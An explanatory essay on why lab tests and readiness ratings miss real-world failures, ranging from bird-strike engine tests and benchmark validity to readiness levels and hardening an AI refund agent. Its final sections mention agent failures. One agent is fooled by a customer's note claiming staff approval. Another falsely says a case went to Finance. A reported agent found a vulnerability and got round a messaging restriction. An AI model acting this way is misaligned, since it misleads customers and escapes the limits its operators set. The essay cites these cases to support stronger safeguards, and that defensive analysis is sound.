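Before the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) certifies a new jet engine, engineers bolt it to an outdoor stand, run it at full climbing speed and fire dead birds into it from a compressed-air cannon. Downer (2009), in *Epistemological Chicken*, asked what this test shows. Under the rules he described, an engine had to take in one four-pound bird (eight pounds for very large engines), a volley of eight 1.5-pound birds, and a volley of sixteen three-ounce birds. The engine was allowed to stop after the large bird, but not to catch fire or throw pieces of blade through its casing. After the smaller birds, it had to keep at least 75% of its power.

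Experts disputed almost every detail of the bird tests for aircraft engines. The rules fixed the weight of the birds but not the species, and testers often used chickens, which are cheap but rarely fly into engines. Engineers had found that small changes in a bird's volume or density could alter the mass that each blade has to slice. The tests used sixteen small birds to represent a flock, but one airliner left 430 dead starlings on a runway in Dallas. The rules included no volleys of large birds. In January 2009, a flock of Canada geese brought down US Airways Flight 1549, which landed on the Hudson River.

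The argument over speed shows why a more realistic test is not always a better one. The cannon fired birds at 200 knots, roughly the speed of an airliner at take-off and landing, while critics wanted 250 knots, the usual speed limit below 10,000 feet. The FAA replied that 200 knots probably put the most stress on the critical part of the blade, so a faster test would be easier to pass. The Airline Pilots Association called that an unproven assumption.

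Even the result of a test could be disputed. In a later version of the essay, Downer explained that the FAA could order another test after an "unrepresentative" outcome, such as two birds hitting the same blade. Collins and Pinch called the underlying problem the *experimenter's regress*. To know whether someone has done a test properly, you need to know the correct result, which is what the test was supposed to establish.

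Downer concluded that no test can close the gap between the laboratory and the world. He also considered the safety of modern air travel "indisputable", and noted that airliner engines regularly take in birds with hardly any effect. If the tests prove so little, confidence in airliners must come partly from other evidence. The first version of his essay warned against thinking we know a complex machine before we have long experience with it. The later version extended the warning to machines we have long experience with, which is harder to reconcile with the safety record.

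### Testing in society

An obvious remedy is to test a technology where people will use it. Marres and Stark (2020) argued in *Put to the Test* that engineers running such trials now often test society itself, because the trials deliberately change the settings in which people live. Sociologists in the 1980s had studied the social conventions inside technical tests, such as the agreements among experts that let them accept a missile's measured accuracy as fact.

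Their examples include a much older one, the atomic bomb, which worked but did harm that its makers had not set out to measure. When the US Army exploded the first bomb in New Mexico in July 1945, it monitored radiation at ground level for only 200 miles around. The next month, Kodak's photographic film began to show foggy patches. A company physicist traced them to packing paper made from corn husks, which fallout had contaminated some 1,300 miles from the explosion. After further bomb tests, volunteers in St. Louis began collecting children's baby teeth in 1958 to measure the effects. Children born in 1954 had four times as much radioactive strontium in their teeth as those born in 1951.

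Street trials of self-driving cars are a more recent case. They test both the car and ways of winning public support. People outside the trial can also interfere in ways engineers are unlikely to anticipate. The artist James Bridle, for example, trapped an autonomous car by laying a circle of salt around it on the road.

Marres and Stark offered these cases as material to think with and did not claim to prove a theory. Still, the cases suggest that testing in real settings has limits. A street trial has real pedestrians and real weather, but it may also have safety drivers, chosen routes and curious onlookers. Its results may not hold once these are gone.

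### Distribution shift

A trained AI model avoids the problems of scale that Bosch faced, but the judgement of similarity remains, and the usual way of testing a model makes it easy to overlook. Researchers score the model on a random portion of their labelled examples that they held back from training. If *P* is the distribution from which all the examples came, the score estimates the model's average error on it:

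R_P(f) = E₍ₓ,ᵧ₎∼P [ loss(f(x), y) ]

Here *f(x)* is the model's answer to input *x*, *y* is the right answer, and the loss measures how wrong the model's answer is. In use, the inputs come from another distribution *Q*, and R_Q(f) is the quantity that matters to users. Random selection makes the test data resemble the training data, but it doesn't make either resemble the inputs that occur in use.

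*Distribution shift* is a difference between the data a model was trained or tested on and the data it receives in use. The inputs may change, as when a farmer photographs a plant at dusk. The correct answer for a given input may also change, as when a new strain of a disease causes the same spots as an old disease.

A system can also fail because the mix of cases changes, even if its error rates stay the same. Suppose a detector catches 95% of diseased plants and wrongly flags 5% of healthy ones. In a test set where half the plants are diseased, 95% of its alarms are correct. In a field of 10,000 plants where only 100 are diseased, it raises 95 correct alarms and 495 false ones, so only 16% are correct and a farmer would soon learn to ignore them.

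### Shortcut learning

A model learns a *shortcut* when it relies on something that accompanies the right answer in its training data but not in use. The background pixels that Noyan found in the PlantVillage photographs made a shortcut possible. *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour, Heller and colleagues, 2020) discusses a skin-lesion classifier that relied heavily on surgical ink. Doctors had drawn marks around lesions they judged cancerous. The ink therefore indicated their opinion, which might draw on information missing from the photograph, so the most accurate possible model for those photographs would have to use the ink. A clinic, however, wants the classifier's answer before a doctor has marked the lesion.

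Holding back some of the photographs for testing does not expose the problem, because they have ink on them too. Mukundan, Gupta and Banerjee (2026) point out in *Validity, Reliability, and Transparency in Artificial Intelligence Regulation* that a random split of one dataset can preserve the same artefact in both parts. More photographs from the same clinic would not help either, but photographs from a clinic where nobody uses ink would break the connection.

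### Fifty models with the same score

D'Amour and colleagues showed that two models trained in the same way on the same data often fail in different ways, which shortcuts and shifts alone do not explain. They call a training procedure *underspecified* when it could produce many different models that score equally well on held-back data. Developers cannot use the score to choose between these models, so they end up with one by chance or convenience.

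They introduced the idea with a simple model of an epidemic, in which β is the number of people each infected person infects per day at the start, and *D* is the number of days a person stays infectious. While nearly everybody is still susceptible, infections grow at the rate β − 1/*D*, so early case counts determine only that difference. The values β = 0.3 and *D* = 5 give growth of 0.1 per day, as do β = 0.15 and *D* = 20, so both pairs fit the early data equally well. But about 6% of the population is infected at the peak in the first case, and about 30% in the second. More precise early counts would not help to choose between them.

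In their main experiment, D'Amour and colleagues trained 50 copies of ResNet-50, a standard image classifier, on the ImageNet collection of photographs. The copies differed only in the random seed, a number that sets the starting values and other chance elements of training. They also trained 30 versions of a larger classifier, BiT, varying the seed and how they set the starting values for the last stage of training. They ran *stress tests* on the models, using inputs designed to reveal particular weaknesses. Some tests used degraded versions of the ordinary test images, and another used ObjectNet, a collection of images of familiar objects in unusual settings. The table gives the average accuracy, with the standard deviation between models in percentage points.

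| | Ordinary test | Pixelated images | Changed contrast | ObjectNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 75.9% (0.1) | 19.7% (2.4) | 9.1% (0.8) | 25.9% (0.2) |
| BiT | 86.2% (0.1) | 55.5% (0.8) | 46.2% (1.9) | 52.0% (0.5) |

Distribution shift causes the falls in accuracy from left to right. The brackets show underspecification. The ResNet-50 models differed about 24 times as much on pixelated images as on the ordinary test, and their ordinary scores did not reliably predict which would do better. On ObjectNet the spread was only about twice as large as on the ordinary test, so the size of the effect depends a good deal on the stress test.

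The same thing happened with models meant for clinics. Ten models for detecting diabetic eye disease in retinal photographs differed only in the random start of their last stage of training. Their accuracy varied more on a type of camera absent from the training data than on the standard test. Two of them gave similarly reliable confidence estimates for the familiar cameras, but their reliability differed on the new one. Evidence from a skin-condition classifier was weaker because, for most skin types, chance could explain the variation in accuracy between versions.

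The findings are from 2020, and the language models in the study had 340 million parameters, very few by the standards of 2026, so the numbers do not describe current systems. But the reasoning still applies wherever developers choose a model by a score that many different models could reach.

Underspecification supports premise 2 of the hardening argument more strongly than shortcuts do. A shortcut can be blamed on careless data collection, but a team that has sound data and follows the standard procedure correctly can still end up with the wrong one of fifty models. Underspecification also gives some reason for optimism, because one of the fifty may be a better model that is just as accurate on the ordinary test, and a team with the right stress test could identify it in the laboratory.

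### What a benchmark measures

The tests discussed so far measured the right ability under the wrong conditions. A *benchmark*, a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule for comparing AI models, may measure a different ability altogether. *Construct validity* is the degree to which a score supports the claim people base on it. For example, researchers use the benchmark GSM8K to measure multi-step mathematical reasoning. Its tasks are school word problems, and a model gets credit for a problem when its final answer exactly matches the correct one. A high score shows reasoning only if the model could not have got those answers in some other way.

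For *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns et al., 2025), 29 experts reviewed 445 articles that introduced benchmarks for language models at leading conferences between 2018 and 2024. Most of the articles (78.2%) defined what they meant to measure, but 47.8% of those definitions were contested. Only 53.4% of the articles offered any evidence of construct validity, and 16.0% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results. Fewer than 10% of the benchmarks used complete real-world tasks. Pairs of experts who read the same article agreed only moderately, so the percentages are approximate.

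A laboratory result often fails in use because the test reused material that happened to be available. Bean and colleagues gave the example of testing a model on questions from a mathematics exam that forbids calculators. The examiners chose numbers that are easy to work with by hand, so the model's score would not predict its performance on larger numbers.

A more extreme case comes from ReXVQA, a benchmark of multiple-choice questions about chest X-rays. In *Mirage*, Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2026) trained a small text-only language model on the benchmark's public questions, with the X-rays removed. On held-out questions, it beat every frontier model in their comparison and beat radiologists by more than 10% on average. The model must have found clues in the wording of the questions and the pattern of the answers, so its score was not evidence that it could read X-rays.

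That model had trained on more than half a million questions of the same kind. The frontier models had no such training, so Asadi and colleagues tested four of them on six other benchmarks, with and without the images. Without images, they kept 70–80% of their accuracy on average. Lucky guesses explain part of this, since one of the benchmarks consists of yes-or-no questions, but not all of it. On a microscopy benchmark with five options per question, where guessing would give about 20%, OpenAI's GPT-5.1 scored 61.5% with images and 44% without, so it kept more than half of its advantage over guessing when the images were removed.

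Asadi and colleagues proposed cleaning a benchmark by removing every question that any of the compared models had answered correctly without the image. For the microscopy benchmark this left 23% of the questions, and GPT-5.1 scored 15.4% on them. That is worse than guessing, because the method also removes questions that models answered correctly by luck. Three models guessing independently among five options would eliminate about half the questions. The cleaned score is so a poor measure of how well a model uses images, and Asadi and colleagues warned against treating it as an absolute one. Their simpler recommendation, to report how much a score changes when the images are removed, avoids this problem.

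A benchmark with good construct validity can still be misleading. Mukundan and colleagues gave retinal screening as a well-founded case, because diabetic eye disease has a clinical definition and signs visible in a photograph. They distinguished construct validity from *external validity*, which is whether the evidence extends to the people and places where the system will be used. The ten retinal models were designed to detect the right disease, but they still diverged when the camera changed.

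### From scores to usefulness

Even a valid score describes the model's output, while users care about what happens to their own work. Mondal and Bhardwaj (2026), in *Benchmarked Yet Not Measured*, examined 28 cases in which people had put AI to use in fields such as education, healthcare and software. They described three ways in which scores and usefulness come apart:

- *Proxy displacement* happens when an easy measure replaces the thing that matters. Programs that pass their tests can still be insecure, and one study found security weaknesses in about 40% of the solutions from a coding assistant.
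- *Temporal collapse* is the mistake of treating performance with the AI's help as lasting ability. Students may finish more exercises and remember less.
- *Distributional concealment* occurs when a good average hides poor results for particular groups.

They proposed measuring *utility* instead, as the change in what a person can do:

U = C_after − C_before

*C* is a list of measures, such as decision quality and how much the person remembers, taken separately for each kind of user. The baseline can be what the person could do before using the system, which shows lasting change, or what they can do without it at the same moment, which shows the value of the help.

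Their 28 cases show that good scores can accompany poor results, but not how often this happens. Measuring usefulness in the real world also still requires a controlled comparison. Programmers who start using an assistant in January may be better by June because of six more months of practice. To tell whether the assistant helped, someone has to compare them with similar programmers who worked without it.

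Laboratory tests are still worth running even though they are artificial. *EvalSafetyGap* (Ulurmak and Kurban, 2026), a review of 373 studies of evaluation and safety, cited evidence that 29 of 60 widely used benchmarks no longer separated the best models well. It still called benchmarks "indispensable", provided that people interpret the scores with care. The experiments that exposed the weaknesses of testing were also controlled tests. Asadi and colleagues removed the images but kept the questions the same, and D'Amour and colleagues changed little except the random seed.

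Outside the laboratory, many things change at once, so it is usually hard to tell which of them caused a failure. A hospital that installed one of the ten retinal models and bought the new type of camera would see only that model's results. If the results were bad, the staff could not tell whether every model would do badly with that camera or they had happened to get one that did.

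## How is readiness measured, and what do the scales miss?

Managers often have to fund a technology before anyone has seen how it behaves in use, and many rely on a rating of its maturity. The best-known rating is the *technology readiness level* (TRL), which runs from 1, for a basic principle, to 9, for a system proven in operation.

### From space missions to research grants

NASA researcher Stan Sadin conceived the first version of the technology readiness scale in 1974, according to NASA's *Technology Readiness Levels Demystified*. It had seven levels, which the agency did not formally define until 1989, and NASA moved to nine in the 1990s. A space mission combines technologies at very different stages, so its planners need to compare the maturity of, for example, a new antenna and a new battery. Mankins (1995), in *Technology Readiness Levels*, described the scale as a way to make such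 comparisons consistent and noted that NASA had used it "on-and-off" for many years.

The US Air Force took up the scale in the 1990s. In *Better Management of Technology Development Can Improve Weapon System Outcomes* (1999), the General Accounting Office (GAO, now the Government Accountability Office), which audits federal spending for Congress, urged the whole Department of Defense to adopt the scale or something like it. In 2001 the department endorsed the levels for major new programmes. The European Commission built them into Horizon 2020, its research funding programme from 2014, and the successor to Horizon 2020 often uses them to decide which projects can apply for which grants.

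The wording became looser as the scale spread. NASA's level 7 requires a prototype that works in space, while the European level 7 requires an "operational environment", which each applicant must interpret. American definitions also differ from one another. In a worked example, GAO put an aircraft radio at level 6 after a laboratory demonstration, whereas NASA's level 6 requires a demonstration in a relevant environment, on the ground or in space. KTN's *Technology Readiness Levels (TRL)*, a guide from a British innovation network, suggests that the scale still works best in fields such as aerospace and nuclear engineering, where a product combines several partly developed technologies.

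### Rating a fall sensor

Suppose a small company wants to make a wall-mounted radar that notices when an elderly person falls at home and alerts a call centre. It might climb the scale like this:

| Level | What the level requires, in short | The fall sensor |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Basic principles | Physicists know that a moving body changes the frequency of the radio waves it reflects |
| 2 | A concept for an application | An engineer proposes that a fall would leave a recognisable pattern |
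| 3 | Proof of the critical function | Software tells a falling dummy from a falling coat |
| 4 | Components working in a laboratory | Radar chip, software and phone link raise an alarm on a workbench |
| 5 | Components working in a relevant environment | The same boards detect volunteers falling onto mats in a mock flat |
| 6 | A prototype in a relevant environment | A boxed unit copes with a dog and a second person in the mock flat |
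| 7 | A prototype in the operational environment | Twelve units run for three months in occupied flats |
| 8 | The finished system, qualified by tests | The final product passes its approval tests, connected to a real call centre |
| 9 | The finished system, proven in operation | Units that customers bought have worked through a year of ordinary service |

At level 7 the company has good news to report. Four residents fell during the trial and the units detected all four. But the company's own engineers installed every unit, and one of them drove over whenever a light turned red. Much of what a care provider would need to know is still open:

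- Training: can a night-shift worker who has had ten minutes of instruction tell a fall alarm from a fault warning?
- Maintenance: who checks a sensor that has been silent for a year, and who notices that a resident has moved a wardrobe in front of it?
- Supply: will the radar chip still be on sale when the first units need replacing?
- Ownership of failures: if a resident lies on the floor all night, does the company, the call centre or the care provider investigate?

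The level 7 definition covers only the prototype, so the company did not overlook any of these. *Beyond Model Readiness* (2026) argues that the levels have the same gap for AI in public services, because they rate the technology but leave out institutional requirements such as data-sharing agreements and human oversight. The standard wording of level 8 does not mention training or documentation, but an organisation can add such requirements, as NOAA did in its own level 8.

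### Factories and field tests

In 2005 the US Department of Defense adopted a separate scale for supply, *manufacturing readiness levels*, which rates whether a maker can produce a technology in quantity, at a known cost and to a steady quality. The levels run from 1 to 10. A maker at level 4 can produce the technology in a laboratory, one at level 8 has shown that a pilot production line works, and one at level 10 is producing at full rate. The scale's designers meant its numbers to roughly match the technology levels, but a project can be far ahead on one scale and behind on the other. If an engineer with a doctorate tuned each of the twelve fall sensors by hand, the company could be at technology level 7 and manufacturing level 4. Manufacturing levels also don't measure whether a care worker could keep the sensor running.

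The American armed forces divide tests into two kinds. In *developmental testing*, engineers check a design against its specification and fix the faults they find. In *operational testing*, typical military users operate the equipment in realistic combat conditions, and evaluators judge whether it is effective and whether ordinary units can keep it working. A Pentagon office independent of the developers oversees operational tests, and a major weapon normally has to go through them before full-rate production.

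For the fall sensor, a developmental test might be 200 staged falls at measured angles. In an operational test, a care provider would receive boxed units and a manual, with no engineers around, and testers would count how many falls led to someone arriving at the door. Only the operational test would reveal that staff had muted the alarms, but it comes late, when changes are expensive. GAO's *A More Constructive Test Approach Is Key to Better Weapon System Outcomes* (2000) found that problems emerging late in testing were a major source of disruption in defence programmes.

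### The valley of death

Many technologies stall between levels 5 and 7, in a funding gap that people in the field call the *valley of death*. The work no longer produces the new findings that research funders pay for, but it is still too risky for those who pay for products.

GAO reported that the Pentagon typically funded its science organisations only as far as readiness level 5. In the 1999 research and development budget, weapon-specific development had $29.6 billion, or 79%, while advanced technology development had $3.5 billion. The easiest way to fund the next stage was therefore to put an unfinished technology into a weapon programme. Programmes were willing to take it because they competed for money by promising unique performance. An acquisition official complained that programmes then had to "pull double duty", inventing a technology while building a product around it.

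A funding gap does not always mean the system has failed, because some technologies work but are not worth buying. An investor who refuses to pay for level 6 may have judged correctly. The gap does harm when nobody has the money to find out whether a technology is worth buying, or when a project can get money only by overstating its readiness.

### GAO's comparison of programmes

GAO examined whether putting unfinished technologies into products had measurable consequences. It asked the managers of 23 technologies, 19 from five weapon programmes and four from Ford and Hughes, to rate how mature each technology had been when it entered its product. The ratings ranged from 2 to 9. For four products, GAO could also report what happened afterwards.

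| Product | Levels of its key technologies at launch | Cost growth | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comanche helicopter | 5, 5, 3, 3, 3 | 101% | 120% |
| BAT anti-tank munition | 2, 3, 3, 3, 3 | 88% | 62% |
| Hughes HS-702 satellite | 6 | None | None |
| Ford Jaguar | 8, 8 | None | None |

*Launch* here means the start of a development programme, years before anyone uses the product. At that point the Army knew the BAT's most important technology, a sensor for locating tanks by their sound, only from paper studies. It built the first prototype of the sensor more than six years later.

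The pattern is striking, but it comes from only four products. If maturity made no difference, two overruns among four products would still fall on the two least mature ones one time in six. GAO had also picked companies known for developing products quickly, so their success may reflect good management in general. Developing a car also differs from developing an attack helicopter. The managers gave their ratings after they knew which technologies had caused trouble. GAO noted that changes to funding and scope had also contributed to the Comanche's problems.

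Comparing technologies within the Comanche programme gives better evidence, because they shared the same budget and politics. The rotor and engine were at readiness level 5 when the programme began, and they added little to the overruns. The night-vision sensor and integrated avionics started at level 3, and about ten years later neither had passed level 5. This comparison avoids many of the differences between an army and a car maker, but it covers only a handful of parts.

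GAO's figures also do not show that maturing a technology first is cheaper overall. Ford had worked on voice controls for more than ten years before they entered the Jaguar programme, and the "none" in the table leaves out whatever that work cost. The companies treated such spending as confidential. An official at one of them described the approach as "moving discovery to the left", which also means that some of the cost falls before the counting starts. Most of the leading companies began product development only when a technology had reached level 8, while the Pentagon set its budgets and schedules midway through technology development, when it knew much less. Part of the overrun may therefore reflect how early the Pentagon made its estimate.

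There is still good reason to expect savings from solving problems before launch, when a small team is waiting for the answer rather than a large engineering force. GAO cited industry experts who estimated a tenfold saving from solving a problem before product development instead of after it. GAO did not say how they arrived at that figure, so it gives premise 4 of the hardening argument only modest support.

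The larger limitation for the hardening argument is that GAO measured cost growth and delay, which describe how a development project went. A product can arrive on time and then break down in service. One of GAO's encouraging cases, the Marine Corps' Advanced Amphibious Assault Vehicle, had matured its main technologies early and was within 15% of its cost and schedule estimates in 1999. Its successor under a new name proved unreliable in operational testing, and the government cancelled it in 2011 after years of rising costs. A high readiness level also doesn't make a technology worth having. Ford's night-vision system was at level 8 when the Jaguar team rejected it because it missed its cost target.

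GAO concluded that the Pentagon should wait for a readiness level equivalent to 7 before committing to develop and produce a weapon. Its evidence supports that advice reasonably well. The advice concerns when to start building a product, which is a different decision from when to let people rely on one.

### Levels for machine learning

A trained model raises problems that NASA's scale did not cover, because its behaviour depends on data that can change after launch. Lavin, Gilligan-Lee and colleagues (2021), in *Technology Readiness Levels for Machine Learning Systems*, adapted the scale in a paper that *Nature Communications* published the following year. Their levels run from 0 to 9:

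- Levels 0 to 2 cover theory, small experiments, and tests on simulated data or public benchmarks.
- At level 3 the team turns research code into a sound prototype, and at level 4 it has to use real data from the intended application.
- Level 5 is the handover from researchers to a product team, where Lavin and colleagues locate the valley of death.
- At level 6 engineers rewrite the code to product standards, and at level 7 they connect it to existing systems.
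- Level 8 includes *shadow deployment*, in which the new system runs on real traffic without its output taking effect. Level 9 is use, with continuous monitoring.

The leaf classifiers' 99% scores on PlantVillage would have been good evidence for level 2 on this scale, seven levels below the top.

Each level ends in a *gated review*, at which a panel either promotes the technology or lists the tasks that remain. At level 0 the panel is just the head of the research team. Product managers usually join at level 4, and by level 8 everyone with a stake in the system is represented. The team also keeps a "TRL card" that records the model's assumptions. A sample card for a brain-tissue classifier lists an accuracy above 97%, with a warning that images must come from exactly the same sensors as the training images and that a new source would mean retraining the whole model. A hospital that had read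 this warning would at least know to ask before buying a different type of camera.

Lavin and colleagues expect projects to go backwards, and call these backward moves *switchbacks*. A team may discover a gap and return a component to research, or a review panel may send it back. Any change to a system in use triggers a compulsory switchback, which returns the changed part to level 7 or lower, where it has to pass the reviews again. Switchbacks are the feedback loops of Kline and Rosenberg's chain-linked model, except that they also lower the component's readiness level. In one project, a detector of manufacturing defects was moved to new sites, where different data upset its balance between false alarms and missed defects. The team took the problem back to an earlier level and added a check for it to the automatic tests.

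The evidence that the method works is weak. Lavin and colleagues call it "proven", but they offer only case studies of projects that used it, with no comparable projects that did not. Their claim that a team would probably have missed a problem without the reviews is a plausible guess. They do warn that the framework resembles "a pilot's checklist, not autopilot". *ProdPilot* (2026) raises a related objection, that reviewers assign the levels rather than deriving them from outcomes. It instead offers a model, trained on 684 real software deployments, that estimates whether a project will deploy. This ties the rating to an outcome, but software can deploy without trouble and still give wrong answers.

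### Google's 28 tests

Breck, Cai and colleagues (2017), in *The ML Test Score*, left research aside and asked how well a team tests and monitors a model that is going into service. They listed 28 tests, seven in each of four areas: data, model development, infrastructure and monitoring. A team gets half a point for running a test by hand and documenting the result, and a full point for running it automatically on a regular basis. The final score is the lowest of the four totals:

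score = min(data, model, infrastructure, monitoring)

A team with 6, 5.5 and 4 points in the first three areas and 0.5 for monitoring therefore scores 0.5, which Breck and colleagues interpret as a warning of possible "serious holes in reliability". A score above 5 counts as exceptional. Taking the minimum stops a team from making up for a neglected area with more work in its strong ones. But a lot of useful work may leave the score unchanged, which Breck and colleagues worried might discourage people.

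Of 36 teams interviewed at Google, a company with a strong testing culture, no more than 80% used even the most common of the 28 tests. One of the least common tests, and perhaps the most important, checks that a model receives the same values in service as it did in training. Teams often calculate these values with two different programs. An advertising system might count a user's clicks over seven days in training but, because of a small programming difference, over six in live use. The model would run normally but predict slightly worse. Mismatches of this kind had caused production problems for many teams.

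Teams discovered faults while answering the questions. One found a thousand-line file of untested code that produced all its model's inputs. A speech team was sure that its system could not be biased because "we just get vectors of numbers", until the interviewers asked how it performed for speakers of African American Vernacular English. Several teams had left monitoring to a larger service that supplied their data or used their output, expecting its engineers to notice any problems.

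These are good reasons to use the list, but they do not validate the score. Breck and colleagues checked their interpretations against internal systems and people's general impressions of those systems, but did not report whether teams with high scores had fewer failures.

### Whether anyone uses them now

Researchers still build on both scales. *RAIL* (Vasquez, Terven and Garay-Jiménez, 2026) merges the levels of Lavin and colleagues with two other schemes and has language models assign the ratings. *Automated Self-Testing as a Quality Gate* (2026) cites the ML Test Score but describes it as designed for traditional machine learning, not generative AI. Many of the score's 28 tests concern *features*, the separate input values that engineers choose for a model, and a chatbot that takes raw text has few of them. The tests for rolling back a bad version or trying a new one on a small share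 of traffic are easy to apply to generative AI.

Citations are poor evidence that companies rate their products on either scale, and it is not known how many, if any, now do. General practice seems to fall short of both. According to *Quality Model for Machine Learning Components* (2026), developers still mostly test properties of the model such as accuracy and neglect what the surrounding system needs from it, such as speed or robustness.

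### What a single number leaves out

All these levels are *ordinal*, meaning they rank technologies without measuring the distance between them, so averaging them can mislead. Suppose project A has parts at levels 2 and 8, and project B has parts at levels 4 and 5. A has the higher average, 5 against 4.5. But if a part typically takes one year to reach level 2, seven to reach level 4, eight to reach level 5 and ten to reach level 8, A's parts have taken 11 years of work in total and B's have taken 15. People average the levels anyway, including Vasquez and colleagues, who call their own scale ordinal. Defenders of the scales can reply that a gate needs only the order, since a manager who refuses everything below level 7 does not have to know how far 6 is from 7.

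Readiness scores are comparable only if different raters agree on what counts as a 7. Vasquez and colleagues had one language model rate ten graduate theses, and the average was 4.7 on NASA's scale but 6.2 on a version of the same nine levels adapted for AI. One thesis earned a 7 because its algorithm had reconstructed a single physical object with a real camera, which would ordinarily count as a laboratory demonstration. The study is weak evidence about human panels because it used only ten theses and one model, and no experts rated the theses for comparison. Still, changing only the wording of the levels raised the ratings of most of the theses.

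Another criticism is that the levels rate individual parts, while many failures occur when parts have to work together. The contractor for the Comanche's avionics struggled to get separate modules to work at the same time within the size and weight limits. Lavin and colleagues rate a system at the level of its least mature part, so an excellent component can't hide a poor one. But under this rule, two level 9 parts that have never worked together still make a level 9 system. A stronger reply is that the upper levels are supposed to apply to the whole system. In GAO's radio example, level 8 requires a test in the cockpit of the intended aircraft, alongside the equipment the radio has to work with. The criticism then applies mainly to managers who add up component ratings and skip that test.

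People and data can also be the weak part of a system. *Rethinking Technological Readiness in the Era of AI Uncertainty* (Browne and Bailey, 2025) proposed requiring a military AI system to meet a minimum standard on each of five further criteria as it moves up the levels. An earlier version of the idea, *A Proposed Framework for Artificial Intelligence Safety and Technology Readiness Assessments* (Browne, Pike and Bailey), included the readiness of the people and of the data. Vasquez and colleagues report that some commercial systems at technology level 9 scored only level 1 on that scale. Adding criteria catches more problems but also gives raters more judgements to disagree about.

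The most serious criticism for AI is that a rating can lapse. Level 9 requires successful missions, so the space shuttle's booster joint qualified well before the Challenger launch, even though it had not been proven in freezing weather. The levels also don't specify how many successes would show that a system rarely fails, which is a statistical question. One remedy is to state the conditions with the rating, so that the joint would have been at level 9 only for warm launches. Vasquez and colleagues take a similar approach when they rate each system for the range of uses claimed for it.

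Changes to the technology itself are easier to handle in hardware than in machine learning. In NASA's example, an engineer's idea for a major improvement to the shuttle's fuel cells would start at level 1, while the original design stayed at 9 and could keep flying until the new one was ready. A retrained model usually replaces the old one on the same day. Under the compulsory switchback of Lavin and colleagues, a model that learns from new data every night would drop to level 7 each time, and no review panel could meet that often. Breck and colleagues handle such updates with automatic checks that can block a new version before it goes live. They also want an alert whenever a system that supplies the data changes, so they recommend subscribing to announcements from the team that runs it and making sure that team knows someone depends on it.

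## What do engineers do to harden a system?

Engineers do the work that moves a system from one readiness level to the next. Suppose an online shop wants an *AI agent*, a system that uses tools to carry out a task in several steps, to handle refund requests. The agent's language model can search the shop's orders, read the refund policy, send payments and write to customers. In a demonstration, it reads a complaint about a broken kettle, finds the order, returns $40 and writes a polite reply. The shop gets 2,000 requests a day, and few will be as simple as this one.

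### Stating the operating conditions

Engineers begin by writing down what the agent must do and under what conditions. For example, *trajectory-judge* (2026) specifies a refund agent that must verify the customer's identity, look up the order, read the policy for that item and confirm eligibility before it refunds any money. It must then refund exactly the authorised amount, or escalate if the customer is not eligible. It may act only on information from the request or from earlier steps, and may tell the customer only what it has observed. An agent that refunds the right amount without checking the customer's identity has failed, even if the customer is satisfied.

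The shop also has to state its operating conditions, such as which languages and currencies the agent handles and how many requests it can take at once. *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (Pan, Hong and Xie, 2026), a review of how established methods apply to AI, argues that a reliability claim is valid only with a definition of failure, stated operating conditions and documented evidence.

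Writing down the rules can expose contradictions before anyone builds the system. In one test from *An Alignment Benchmark for Enterprise Agents on Era by Eon* (2026), the operator forbids a support agent to tell customers that the company has refused a refund. The agent must instead say that the request is with Finance, though nobody has sent it there. The agent can be honest only by disobeying, so the operator needs to fix the instruction rather than the model. But no specification covers circumstances its writers never imagined, such as a customer paying half the price with a gift card that later expires.

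### Listing the ways it can fail

In *failure mode and effects analysis* (FMEA), engineers go through a system part by part. They ask how each part could fail, what would follow, how bad that would be and whether anyone would notice. The method is decades old: *Monitoring Agentic Systems Before They're Reliable* (2026) cites a US military procedure for it from 1980. A short version for the refund agent might look like this, with four of the failures taken from the Eon benchmark:

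| Failure mode | Effect | Severity | Would anyone notice? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The payment service goes down | Refunds stop for an hour | Low | At once, from error messages |
| The agent pays twice after a timeout | The shop loses the price of a kettle | Low each time, but it adds up | Only by comparing payments with orders |
| It confuses two customers with similar accounts | A stranger gets the money | High | When the right customer complains |
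| It believes a customer's note claiming that staff approved a full refund | The shop pays a false claim, and others copy the trick | High | Rarely, because the refund looks authorised |
| It promises a refund above its limit | The shop has to pay or break its word | Medium | If somebody reads the reply |
| It claims to have passed a case to Finance | The customer waits for nothing | Medium | When the customer asks again |

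The table helps the shop decide what to work on. Outages may be the most common of these failures, but they are harmless and obvious, while false claims about Finance could continue for months.

The severity ratings are judgements. *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (2026) bases similar ratings on how far the harm could spread, whether anyone can reverse it, how independently the agent was acting and whether someone could detect the problem in time. It describes them as illustrative, not as validated risk scores. Many engineers multiply ratings for severity, frequency and difficulty of detection to get a priority number. Multiplying these ratings has the same weakness as averaging readiness levels.

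An FMEA also tends to miss failures that happen only when several parts go slightly wrong together. Pan, Hong and Xie describe a maintenance assistant that retrieves an outdated procedure. The language model presents the procedure as current and a technician accepts it, though no single component appears to have failed.

### Margins, redundancy and hard limits

A *margin* is the room between normal operation and the point where harm begins. If the payment service usually answers within two seconds, the agent might wait ten before treating the request as failed. If the shop could afford to lose $500 on a mistaken refund, it might let the agent refund only up to $100 without approval. Margins allow for ordinary variation, but a ten-second wait doesn't help when an answer arrives an hour later.

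*Redundancy* means having a second part that can catch the first part's errors or take over when it fails. The shop could have another model review every refund. Suppose the agent wrongly approves 2% of requests and the reviewer misses 5% of the wrong approvals. If the two err independently, only one request in 1,000 ends in a wrong refund. But if the reviewer is a copy of the same model and shares half of the agent's blind spots, it misses at least half of the wrong approvals, and at least one request in 100 ends in a wrong refund. Pan, Hong and Xie cite experiments in which agents built on the same model often failed together, and they warn against multiplying failure rates without evidence that the failures are independent.

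A *hard limit* is a rule that ordinary software enforces, whatever the model outputs. In an example from *LedgerAgent* (2026), a customer wanted $989.70 back on a Mastercard after paying with a gift card. A program compared the proposed destination with the order's payment history and blocked the refund. The agent explained the rule, the customer reluctantly agreed, and the money went to the gift card. The program only compares records, so a customer's arguments can't change the result.

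An instruction in the prompt gives weaker protection than a limit enforced outside it. For *How Do Practitioners Build SE Agents?*, Lyu, Williams and colleagues (2026) interviewed people who build agents for software engineering. One described an agent that spent nearly an hour writing scripts until it found a vulnerability and got round a restriction on broadcasting messages. In a follow-up survey, 80.8% of respondents rated it effective to enforce high-risk limits outside the prompt, for example by restricting the agent's access or requiring a person's authorisation.

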